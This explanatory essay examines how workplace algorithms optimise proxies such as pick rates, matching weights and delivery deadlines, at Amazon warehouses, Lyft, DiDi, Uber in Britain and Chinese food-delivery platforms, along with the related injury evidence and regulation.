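Because the system compares workers with each other, somebody always gets a warning, whereas nobody would have had one under a fixed minimum of 200. The rate needed to avoid a warning has also risen by 15%, even though no manager decided to raise it. The warehouse gains little from this, because the group's average has only risen from 295 to about 299.

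Slowing down to keep next month's target from rising doesn't help here either, unless everyone in the building does it together. A picker who slows down alone becomes the slowest this week.

In 2020, Amazon's automatic warnings went only to workers who were both in the bottom 5% and below half of the expected rate. If the expected rate were 300, a picker working at 150 or more would get no warning, even if they were in the bottom 5%. The second condition could therefore stop the comparison between workers from pushing the work rate steadily up. The committee could not establish whether Amazon still applies this condition. If it does, the expected rate, and how Amazon sets it, matters much more than the comparison.

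### Three indicators before a French court

In France, the dispute was about whether Amazon could collect such measurements at all. The data protection regulator, CNIL, inspected Amazon's French warehouse business in November 2019 and later ruled that three indicators from workers' scanners were illegal. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* defines them precisely:

- The "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
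- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" covers shorter interruptions. The court that later reviewed it described it as a check on the periods just before and after scheduled breaks.

The first of these indicators is unusual because it flags people for working too fast. A worker who scans two items in a second has probably not looked at where the items went, so the indicator guards against one way of inflating a scan count. But it catches only extreme cases. Someone putting away 350 items an hour scans one about every ten seconds, and could work several times faster without triggering it.

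The scanners supplied data for many more indicators than these three. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon tracked 43 quality indicators, and that supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. CNIL accepted that supervisors could use live data to help a worker in difficulty or move staff during a rush. Beyond that, it thought a selection of aggregated figures, perhaps weekly, would be enough.

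CNIL fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. The company replied that it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon also said it would switch off the speed alert and lengthen the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30.

On 23 December 2025, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and held all three indicators lawful, the trade publication PPC Land reported. The court reasoned that the speed alert is meant to find errors and doesn't require anyone to work at a given pace. It found the idle-time indicator proportionate because pauses of less than ten minutes are excluded. It still held that keeping every indicator for 31 days was unlawful, since Amazon could not show that it needed each of them for that long. Amazon had not contested several lesser breaches,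 such as failing to properly inform temporary workers about its privacy policy.

This ruling allows a firm to measure a ten-minute pause but requires it to justify how long it keeps the record. It does not limit how fast the firm may ask people to work.

### Injuries and robots

The HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. That average includes Amazon, which employs about 29% of American warehouse workers according to an estimate reported by Fortune (2023), so the comparison understates the gap between Amazon and other companies. The committee also found that Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies in each of the previous seven years.

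Amazon says that its warehouses are nearly as safe as the industry average and that their safety improves every year. The committee accuses the company of choosing misleading comparisons. An injury rate can improve for years and still be high. The recordable rate is also a proxy. It counts the injuries that firms must report to the federal government, which excludes those that need only first aid. The committee collected accounts of staff at Amazon's on-site clinics who kept treating injuries that a doctor should have seen. If this is common, some of any improvement in the rate could come from how the clinics handle injuries, but the committee did not show how much.

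None of these figures separates the effect of pace from everything else about a warehouse. The arrival of robots provides a better test because it changes the pace of the work. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) uses yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Its record in IE University's repository lists "difference-in-differences-in-differences" as a keyword, which suggests a triple-difference design. Such a design generally compares the change at sites that adopt something with the change at sites that don't, then subtracts a further comparison to remove trends that would have occurred anyway. This is much better than comparing two groups of warehouses at one moment, but weaker than a randomised experiment because Amazon chose where to put the robots.

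Robots were associated with a 40% fall in severe injuries, meaning those that made people miss work, and a 77% rise in non-severe ones. The fall is unsurprising, since robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise at least partly to the faster pace. It was greatest during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). People in robotic centres found the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported pick rates two to three times as high as in traditional centres.

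Whether total injuries rose depends on the initial ratio of severe to non-severe injuries. If a warehouse had five of each per 100 workers, robots would change that to three severe and almost nine non-severe, raising the total from ten to almost twelve. The total would fall only where severe injuries had outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one or more. A firm that judged safety by lost workdays would see the fall in severe injuries but miss the rise in non-severe ones.

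An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal seems to contradict the first result. According to Engadget, it found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its non-robotic ones. The two sources may define a serious injury differently. Reveal also compared separate groups of warehouses, and the robotic sites may have differed from the others in ways besides their use of robots.

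### Project Soteria

Amazon had been studying the same question internally. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, its injury rate fell 40% below the 2019 level, and the company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed more than four million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables that might explain the fall.

Two of these were temporary policy changes. In March 2020, Amazon stopped issuing automatic warnings for slow work, and until May it also let people take unlimited unpaid time off. Soteria concluded that both changes lowered the risk of injury. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning about speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal.

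Soteria proposed that Amazon keep the pause in speed warnings and test more generous time off, but senior leaders rejected both proposals. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted proposals that would cut injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time to customers". When Amazon resumed the warnings that October, it followed the team's suggestion to limit them to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but it later returned to 5%.

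The study's objective also changed. The team had set out to make injuries as rare as possible. Now it looked for the highest rate, *r*, that would keep the likelihood of injury, *P*, below a chosen ceiling:

maximise *r*, subject to *P*(*r*, working conditions) ≤ *P*₀

The goal had changed from reducing injuries to raising speed without exceeding a ceiling on injury risk. Under the new goal, if a policy made the work safer, the firm could increase speed until risk returned to the ceiling, instead of keeping the reduction in injuries. For picking in robotic warehouses, Soteria calculated that Amazon could raise the rate from 282 items an hour to 341 with no more injuries than before. This would have required seven other changes, including full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more warnings, although the same document linked warnings to injuries. The committee found no sign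 that Amazon adopted the plan.

A pilot at a Washington warehouse in 2021 suggested that warehouses can reduce injuries without slowing work much. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, and their muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than when the pilot began. Amazon has since introduced job rotation at some sites, but it did not tell the committee whether it did so because of the pilot.

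Amazon rejects Soteria's analysis as invalid. In 2022, after the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between the robotic shelves arriving at each workstation, Amazon asked another internal group, Core AI, to check the data. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. It found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people were both slower and more "frail", meaning intrinsically more likely to get hurt. Amazon dropped the plan to slow the robots. It tested more frequent safety meetings for new staff instead, and concluded that they reduced injuries.

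Core AI's comparison of faster and slower workers can be correct without showing whether speeding up raises a person's risk of injury. Suppose a strong picker has a 1% chance of injury at 250 items an hour, and one with a bad shoulder has a 2% chance at 100. If working 10% faster raises each person's risk by a tenth, the faster worker is still less likely to be injured. An employer deciding what rate to expect needs to know what happens when the same person speeds up. Core AI could not follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates that Amazon expected of them. It acknowledged that some people might have slowed down because they were already hurt, and that a high target might make people rush.

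Soteria's evidence also has a weakness, because the pandemic changed so much at once. Austin Nichols, a Core AI economist, testified in 2023 that the Soteria team had not controlled for everything else that might explain the fall in injuries, and he disputed that the pause in warnings had caused any of it. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the decision in 2020, because the leaders recorded productivity as their reason for refusing and Core AI's review came two years later. In 2022 another Amazon team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses, but a weak one or none in several other types of site, and its analysis may also have missed confounding factors. Together with the results of Burtch and colleagues, this makes it likely that pace adds to injuries in robotic warehouses, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

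### Project Elderwand

Soteria looked for patterns in injury records. Around 2021, a second team, Project Elderwand, used the strain that each pick puts on the lower back to calculate how many picks a person in a robotic warehouse could safely make. Its limit was 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. The actual average was 2,398 per shift, and some sites went above 3,000. Soteria's "optimised" rate of 341 an hour was 58% above Elderwand's limit.

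The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. It also estimated that every 100 extra picks raise injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of injury, but the gap between them clearly makes the benefit of the limit less certain.

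To enforce the limit, Elderwand proposed to adapt software that already prompted workers every hour to stretch or breathe for 30 seconds. If a worker was on course to exceed 1,940, the program would stop assigning them tasks until they took a break. The system that assigns work would then have applied the health limit itself, without the worker or their manager having to ask.

Amazon ran a small preliminary trial and then dropped the idea. Its lawyers told the committee that the breaks the software suggested "were not effective". In the testimony they cited, an Amazon witness made the narrower claim that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. Elderwand's plan had also stated that the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries, and had defined success by how little it disrupted operations and customers. The failure is therefore evidence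 against the software, but little evidence of whether 1,940 was the right number. Amazon could still have lowered the expected rate without new software. It says that it chose other ways to reduce the strain. It also kept the voluntary prompts, which by its own account had not reduced recordable muscle and joint injuries.

### Laws that regulate the quota

Several American states now regulate warehouse quotas. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what happens if they miss them. It also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. The HELP Committee counted four states with disclosure laws by December 2024 and recommended a federal version that would also require OSHA, the national workplace safety agency, to set a standard for repetitive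 strain.

Such a rule lets employers keep the proxy but requires them to allow for goals it does not measure. In DuPont, for example, both the worker's time in the toilet and the walk would have to count, provided the law treated a limit on idle time as a quota.

Amazon has fought states over what counts as a quota. When California fined it nearly $6 million in June 2024, Amazon responded that it had no fixed quotas. This is literally true of a warning that goes to the slowest 5% of workers, because the rate needed to avoid it depends on how fast their colleagues work and can't be known in advance. If an employer sets a fixed quota, it can write the number down and a regulator can test whether it leaves time for a break. An employer that compares workers with each other can disclose only its method, unless the law makes it state a rate that is always enough to avoid a warning.

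The fine was also small for Amazon, equal to about an hour and a half of its 2023 profit of $36.9 billion. Ordinary safety penalties are even lower. OSHA could charge just over $16,000 for a serious violation, and it proposed less than $300,000 in total penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years.

Washington State tried to use general safety law to regulate the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses. Its labour department issued four citations in 2021 and 2022 over unsafe conditions there, and accused the company of knowingly putting workers at risk. Amazon appealed, and the evidence about Soteria and Elderwand came out partly through the 2023 hearings, where Nichols testified. In July 2024 a judge dismissed the allegations. The agency that hears such appeals overturned the citations, and by December 2024 the state was planning its own appeal.

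## Ride-hailing: how matching and pay are optimised

Amazon told the HELP Committee very little about how it sets the rates it expects. Ride-hailing companies have been more open about their matching software, which decides which driver collects which passenger. Engineers at Lyft and at the Chinese platform DiDi have published the formulas that this software is designed to maximise. But Uber has revealed only some of what determines a British driver's pay for a trip, and the best evidence on pay comes from records that drivers obtained under data protection law.

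### Matching in batches

The obvious way to match is to send each rider the nearest free driver. Suppose two riders want a car and two drivers are free, with these pickup times:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the software matches the closest pair first, driver A goes to rider 1 and driver B drives nine minutes to rider 2, for a total of 11 minutes. Sending A to rider 2 and B to rider 1 takes six minutes in total. Rider 1 waits a minute longer, but rider 2 waits six minutes less, and the drivers have five more minutes between them for other trips.

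Software can find such swaps only if it considers several requests together. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers all its unmatched requests and available drivers into a batch, as Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain. It gives each possible pairing of a rider *i* and a driver *j* a weight, *w*ᵢⱼ, for how good the match would be. It then chooses the matches that maximise

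Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × *a*ᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the software makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. No rider can have more than one driver, or the reverse. If each weight is the pickup time with a minus sign, the first assignment above scores −11 and the second −6, so the second wins.

The same calculation works with any weights, so Lyft can change what the system optimises by changing only the weights. Most of its improvements to matching have altered either the weights or the list of pairs the software considers.

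A longer batch gives the software more swaps to choose from, but riders then wait longer to learn which driver is coming. Azagirre and colleagues note that this delay can make riders anxious or lead them to choose an alternative. The risk of losing riders therefore limits how many seconds the software can spend collecting requests.

### Why DiDi did not match by price

DiDi originally broadcast each request to every free driver within a certain radius and gave it to the first who accepted. It later switched to matching requests with drivers centrally, in batches. In *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Tang and colleagues describe two objectives for the system: to maximise the total income of all drivers and to minimise the average pickup distance.

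Drivers received a fixed percentage of each fare, so their total income was proportional to total fares. DiDi's engineers could therefore use a single formula to maximise both drivers' total income and the company's sales.

DiDi weighted each possible match by pickup distance, although price was the more obvious choice. When requests outnumber drivers, software that ranks requests by price serves the expensive trips first, even if the driver has to come a long way. Passengers who want short trips could be passed over repeatedly. DiDi's engineers avoided price because they foresaw that it would fail as a measure once the software optimised for it, an example of Goodhart's law.

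Distance was itself a proxy for passengers' waiting time. DiDi preferred it because the software has the distance when it makes a match but has to predict the waiting time from traffic, weather and other conditions.

### What a driver's next position is worth

Matching by distance ignores where the trip ends. A driver who drops a passenger in a busy district will probably find another quickly, while one who ends up in a quiet suburb may have to drive back empty. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented DiDi's first method for taking this into account. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from the outcomes of its decisions which ones give better results over time.

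The software estimates how much an average driver will go on to earn from each state *s* (a combination of place and time). This estimate is the state's value, V(*s*). In Lyft's example, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before stopping and the other $150, so the value of that state is $225.

A match then gets a weight equal to its *advantage*, the amount by which it improves on the driver's current prospects. Lyft's version is

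advantage = *r* + (1 − *p*) × (γᵈ V(*s′*) − V(*s*))

Here *r* is the expected fare, *p* the probability that somebody cancels, *d* the length of the trip, and *s′* the state the driver ends up in. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later earnings count for less.

Ignoring cancellations and discounting, suppose the driver in Oakland could take a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the value is $210, or a $60 trip to a distant suburb, where it is $130. The first has an advantage of 45 + 210 − 225 = $30, and the second of 60 + 130 − 225 = −$35. The software favours the cheaper trip because it leaves the driver where the value is higher.

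Lyft's system corrects its estimates as it runs. If it moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the San Francisco trip raises Oakland's value by a tenth of $30, from $225 to $228. The value falls a little for every four seconds a driver sits idle. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above those of the previous week and later fell back. DiDi's first version instead learned from past trips, such as a month's worth, and updated its estimates every few days or weeks.

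### What the field tests measured

Both companies tested their methods by switching whole cities between the old and new versions, because two groups of users in the same city would have competed for the same drivers. DiDi alternated every three hours and reversed the order each day. After successful tests, it put the 2018 method into service in more than 20 large Chinese cities. A later version based on a neural network raised total driver income, the share of requests that got a driver, and the share of trips completed by 0.5% to 2%. Qin and colleagues estimate that this could mean hundreds of thousands of extra orders a day across China.

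Lyft tested the method in 2021 and introduced it everywhere later that year. The number of requests for which it couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of trips with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using its own models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers, riders and the company all gained, but the results they list cover failed requests, cancellations, ratings and revenue, not drivers' hourly earnings. The claim is still plausible for the test period, because switching methods every few hours leaves roughly the same drivers on the road, so more trips mean more income per driver.

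More recent work mostly pursues similar aims. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports gains in matching efficiency and user experience at DiDi. *EXHOLD* (2026) examines when DiDi should delay a match, and *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026) simulates a system that can notify more than one driver about the same ride.

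### What the formulas leave out

The published formulas reward fares, and so indirectly completed trips, and penalise long pickups. They contain no term for an individual driver's hourly earnings, how much those earnings vary from day to day, or how long the driver has waited without pay.

Qin and colleagues claim a benefit for fairness. When there are more free drivers than requests, the advantage formula favours drivers in places with poor prospects. But in the 2018 method, a driver's state consists only of a place and a time. A driver who has waited two hours at a railway station therefore has the same value as one who has just dropped off a passenger there, and the formula gives the waiting driver no priority for the next trip.

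Idle time counts in the formulas as a missed chance to earn a fare, so the software reduces it as long as the number of drivers stays the same. DiDi's engineers assumed that drivers and their hours were fixed in advance, but a platform can recruit more drivers. Suppose 100 drivers earn a total of $2,000 an hour, or $20 each. The platform then adds 30 drivers, pickups get faster, and total income rises to $2,340 an hour. DiDi's objective would improve by 17%, but each driver would earn $18 an hour, 10% less than before.

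The matching papers don't show that DiDi or Lyft did this. The example shows only that total income can't reveal the problem. A platform that doesn't pay drivers for waiting also bears almost none of the cost.

### Uber's pay in Britain before and after 2023

In Britain, Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and take a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so drivers no longer receive a fixed share of the fare. It considers the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it hasn't disclosed.

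Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined what happened next. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers request their personal data from platforms. The study covers 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, using records from Uber's own systems rather than drivers' memories or screenshots.

Hourly pay depends on what counts as working time. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The table compares the years before and after dynamic pricing. Its pay figures are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract fuel, insurance and other costs.

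| Average hourly pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition of working time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The difference between the rows suggests that most of the fall came from more time spent waiting. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on a job, which fell from about 60% to 53%. Uber's definition would have shown only a small dip in pay. In most months since 2023, drivers in the sample spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

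Averages across all drivers also include people who joined partway through. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. These figures don't appear to be adjusted for inflation, so they aren't comparable with the table. The drivers whose pay didn't fall tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered.

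Drivers had suspected that turning down jobs could count against them. One described declining two jobs, hearing nothing for a while and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The study doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether accepting more trips leads to better offers or only to less waiting.

### Who gets the larger fares

In response to press reports that Uber sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare, a company spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The study came out later, and its results partly support him. Uber's mean share was still 25% after the change, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

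Binns and colleagues also found that Uber took a larger percentage of the fare on more expensive trips, which the mean doesn't show. Suppose a driver carries one passenger for £10 and another for £40. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it collects £2.50 and £10, or £12.50 in total. If it takes 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, it collects £1 and £16, or £17. The driver earns £4.50 less, but Uber's mean share, the figure it quotes, is still 25%.

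In the drivers' records, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. This increase is less certain than the change in shares because the study mentions no adjustment for inflation here, the earlier period includes the pandemic, and usable fare data are missing for the year in between.

Uber also disputes how to calculate its share. Its weekly figures subtract passenger discounts and fees it passes on, such as London's congestion charge. Binns and colleagues did not subtract these, partly because Uber chooses to offer discounts and partly because the data did not link such costs to particular trips.

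Drivers find this hard to check. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbade drivers to ask passengers what they had paid. Around the end of 2024, it began to show drivers an average share for the week, but not the share for each trip.

### How far the algorithm is to blame

Dynamic pricing directly caused the changing shares, since Uber's share had previously been fixed. The fall in hourly pay could have other causes, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Drivers in the study complained of a recruitment drive that had put thousands of newcomers on the road, which alone would lengthen waits. The sample is also small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had trouble with the company.

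Recruitment is partly connected to the algorithm, though. An oversupply of drivers makes pickups faster and makes each driver less willing to refuse a badly paid trip. Uber gets both benefits, while the drivers aren't paid for the time they spend waiting.

The study's claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. They scored the models by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

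The study's own results give reasons to doubt that the new prices made old patterns useless. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. Both should have failed too if the old patterns no longer held. A score as low as −54 may reflect an unstable model more than Uber's prices. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 well, so drivers could perhaps relearn the patterns, although no individual driver has 1.5 million trips to learn from.

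Prices may become more personal. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on directing different trips to different drivers according to their preferences and past behaviour. Drivers would then be unable to rely on a colleague's experience to judge what to expect.

### Platforms that offer drivers a larger share

A few firms have competed for drivers by taking a smaller share of fares. Juno opened in New York in 2016 with a 10% commission and promised drivers a stake in the company. Its rival Gett bought it the following year and ended the share scheme. Juno closed in 2019, and its owner blamed city regulation. The driver-owned Drivers Cooperative started in New York in 2021 with a 15% commission. Another driver-owned co-operative, in Colorado, has offered drivers 80% of the fare.

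A larger share of each fare doesn't guarantee a higher income, because hourly income also depends on how much of the time a driver has a passenger:

hourly income = fares per hour with a passenger × driver's share × fraction of time with a passenger

Suppose fares come to $40 for each hour with a passenger. A driver who keeps 75% of fares and has a passenger half the time earns $15 an hour, while one who keeps 90% but has a passenger only 35% of the time earns $12.60. The second driver's platform would have to keep its drivers occupied about 42% of the time for them to earn $15 an hour.

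That is difficult for a newcomer. With few drivers spread across a city, the nearest is often far away, so passengers wait longer and may choose a rival. Drivers then get fewer trips, and some leave. Those who remain also lose time to long pickups. The pooling that makes batch matching work therefore favours platforms that are already large. This general argument about the market doesn't establish why Juno failed, since a sale and new regulations preceded its failure.

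Platforms can still differ in how they treat workers. Binns and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Wolt, a food delivery app, whose couriers found its automated management less harsh than Uber's.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. According to Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive*, the directive requires platforms to disclose how they process workers' personal data and limits automated decisions that significantly affect working conditions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

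Parekh and Bell explain in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the Directive also creates a presumption that platform workers are employees, which a platform can try to rebut. This presumption may affect pay more than the rules on software do. The Directive doesn't specify what platforms' formulas should maximise. But if a country's employment law requires platforms to pay for waiting time, extra drivers are no longer almost free, and a platform has a financial reason to keep waiting times short.

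Colorado's narrower law requires platforms to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. This helps a driver judge each offer, but doesn't affect how many other drivers are waiting for the next one.

Two months before the deadline, some EU governments were still at an early stage of writing the Platform Work Directive into national law. The German government confirmed in May 2026 that it was drafting a law, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). It had published no text by 28 September, Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports. On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, passed a resolution asking for a bill. The government is considering whether to make platforms employ their workers directly instead of through subcontractors,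 but doesn't plan to extend the rules to other kinds of work.

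## Food delivery in China: rival platforms and shorter delivery times

Food delivery platforms assign orders to riders in batches, much as Lyft and DiDi assign drivers to passengers, but they also give each rider a deadline. In China, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me together held over 90% of the market by 2020, according to an undergraduate thesis by Zhang. Customers want hot food soon, and riders want to earn a living safely. The platforms' main proxy is how long a delivery takes compared with the time allowed.

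Much of what outsiders know about these limits comes from *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an article that the state-owned magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. Chuang (2020) translated it and added a commentary sympathetic to riders. *Renwu*'s journalists spent six months on the article and spoke to about 30 riders, whose names they changed, as well as station managers, police officers and social scientists. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to talk to them.

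### How an order gets its deadline

A platform has to predict how long an order will take before anyone starts cooking it. Platforms mainly use machine learning for this, according to *STTM* (2024), a paper on delivery times at Ele.me. The prediction covers the time from order to handover, including cooking, collection, the ride and finding the right door. The head of Meituan's delivery algorithm team has said its software even allows for the speed of lifts in tall buildings. Cooking time is harder to predict, even from a restaurant's past orders.

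A summary of a post by Meituan engineers describes a model trained so that its errors favour early arrivals. If that means food arriving before the promised time, the model tends to give longer estimates, which would give riders some extra time.

As with NaviHealth's forecasts, a predicted delivery time becomes a target once someone is penalised for missing it. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) reports riders' accounts that the system sets a deadline for every order and shows the customer a time close to it. *Renwu* found wider gaps. In one screenshot, the customer's app showed a delivery time of 19:12, while the rider had until 19:45. A rider can therefore meet his deadline and still face an angry customer.

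Meituan then assigns the order to a rider. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gathers a city's new orders every 30 seconds and has less than ten seconds to distribute them. For each candidate rider, the system plans a route that includes the new order and gives the match two scores. The "time score" reflects how late the food would arrive compared with the promised time, and the "distance score" reflects how much further the rider would have to travel. The system then looks for the set of assignments with the best overall score.

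A rider may carry as many as five orders at the lunchtime peak. Five orders require ten stops, and each pickup must come before its delivery, so a single rider has 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 possible routes. The system also can't score a set of orders simply by adding their individual scores, because an order that suits a rider on its own may suit him badly alongside two others.

The time score measures deliveries against the promised time, which the platform sets. If the platform cuts the promised time from 45 minutes to 38, the same 40-minute delivery goes from five minutes early to two minutes late. Liang and colleagues write that riders want decent wages in a safe environment, but neither of the two scores they give as examples measures safety.

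### What a late delivery costs the rider

*Renwu* described separate penalties for two groups of riders. Full-time riders belong to a local station, which generally had to keep late orders below 3%. A station that missed this standard could lose part of its fees, including the manager's share. Each year the platforms ranked the stations, much as Amazon compares its warehouse workers, and the bottom 10% in every region risked closure. Gig riders lost half the fee for an order that was even a minute late.

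Bonuses added to the pressure. One gig rider could earn an extra 140 yuan by completing 140 orders in a week with 97% of them on time. A fifth late order would have cost him the whole bonus.

Many delays are outside riders' control. One rider waited 40 minutes for a restaurant to simmer a soup. Another spent 10 to 15 minutes waiting to go up a 74-storey tower in Chongqing that had one lift for deliveries, and about 15 more coming down. A rider in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* could report a slow restaurant up to twice. Each report added six minutes to the deadline for that restaurant's order, but the other meals in his box kept their original deadlines.

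The rider does control what happens on the road. A three-kilometre trip takes about seven minutes at 25 km/h, the legal limit for electric scooters since 2019. At 40 km/h, a typical top speed for the scooters *Renwu* came across, it takes four and a half, so speeding saves less than three minutes. Riding against the traffic can save more, about five minutes an order by one Shanghai rider's estimate. Meituan's navigation sometimes sent riders this way because it gave them walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. A video blogger who tried the job found that the system also used these routes to calculate the time allowed.

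### From an hour to 38 minutes

Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan station for three years, told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was one hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing said his shortest limit for a two-kilometre delivery dropped from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. A Meituan rider in Chongqing said the limit for long-distance orders fell from 50 minutes to 35 at about the same time.

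These are individual recollections, and limits varied by place, so they don't form a national series. They are consistent with the general trend, though. The industry's average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020).

The first cuts may also have been less harsh than they sound. In November 2016 Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, said that deliveries usually arrived within 28 minutes. That average includes short trips, but it suggests that a one-hour limit for three kilometres left riders a lot of spare time. A platform could remove much of that time before most riders had to hurry. Later cuts of the same size would have been harder on riders because they had less spare time left.

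### How fast riding feeds back into the limit

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has followed nearly a hundred riders over four years, explained to *Renwu* why the time limits fell. A second translation, True Story Award's *Takeout Delivery Drivers*, gives her explanation most fully. In her account, riders who fear a penalty speed up, and the platform records their faster times. The algorithm then uses those times to set shorter limits. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes the same vicious cycle.

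This is a ratchet effect made worse by incomplete records. The platform records that a delivery took 29 minutes, but probably not that the rider ran two red lights on the way. A model trained on such records learns how long deliveries take when riders break the law. The platform then requires other riders to match those times, so a rider who stops at every light looks slow.

The account is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has been able to inspect the calculation. Jin's figures also fit a simpler explanation, that managers chose the new limits themselves, perhaps after seeing in the data that riders could meet them. He received three separate notices from Meituan to speed up, and his limit fell in steps of 15 and seven minutes. A model that adjusted itself to new data would more likely have lowered the limit gradually.

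### What the accident figures can show

*Renwu* took its accident figures from city traffic police. In Shanghai, a delivery rider was hurt or killed every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. In Shenzhen, police counted 12 casualties among riders in three months of 2017. Police in Chengdu recorded nearly 10,000 traffic offences by riders over seven months of 2018, and 196 accidents that injured or killed 155 people. That is about five casualties a week, which the article rounds up to one a day.

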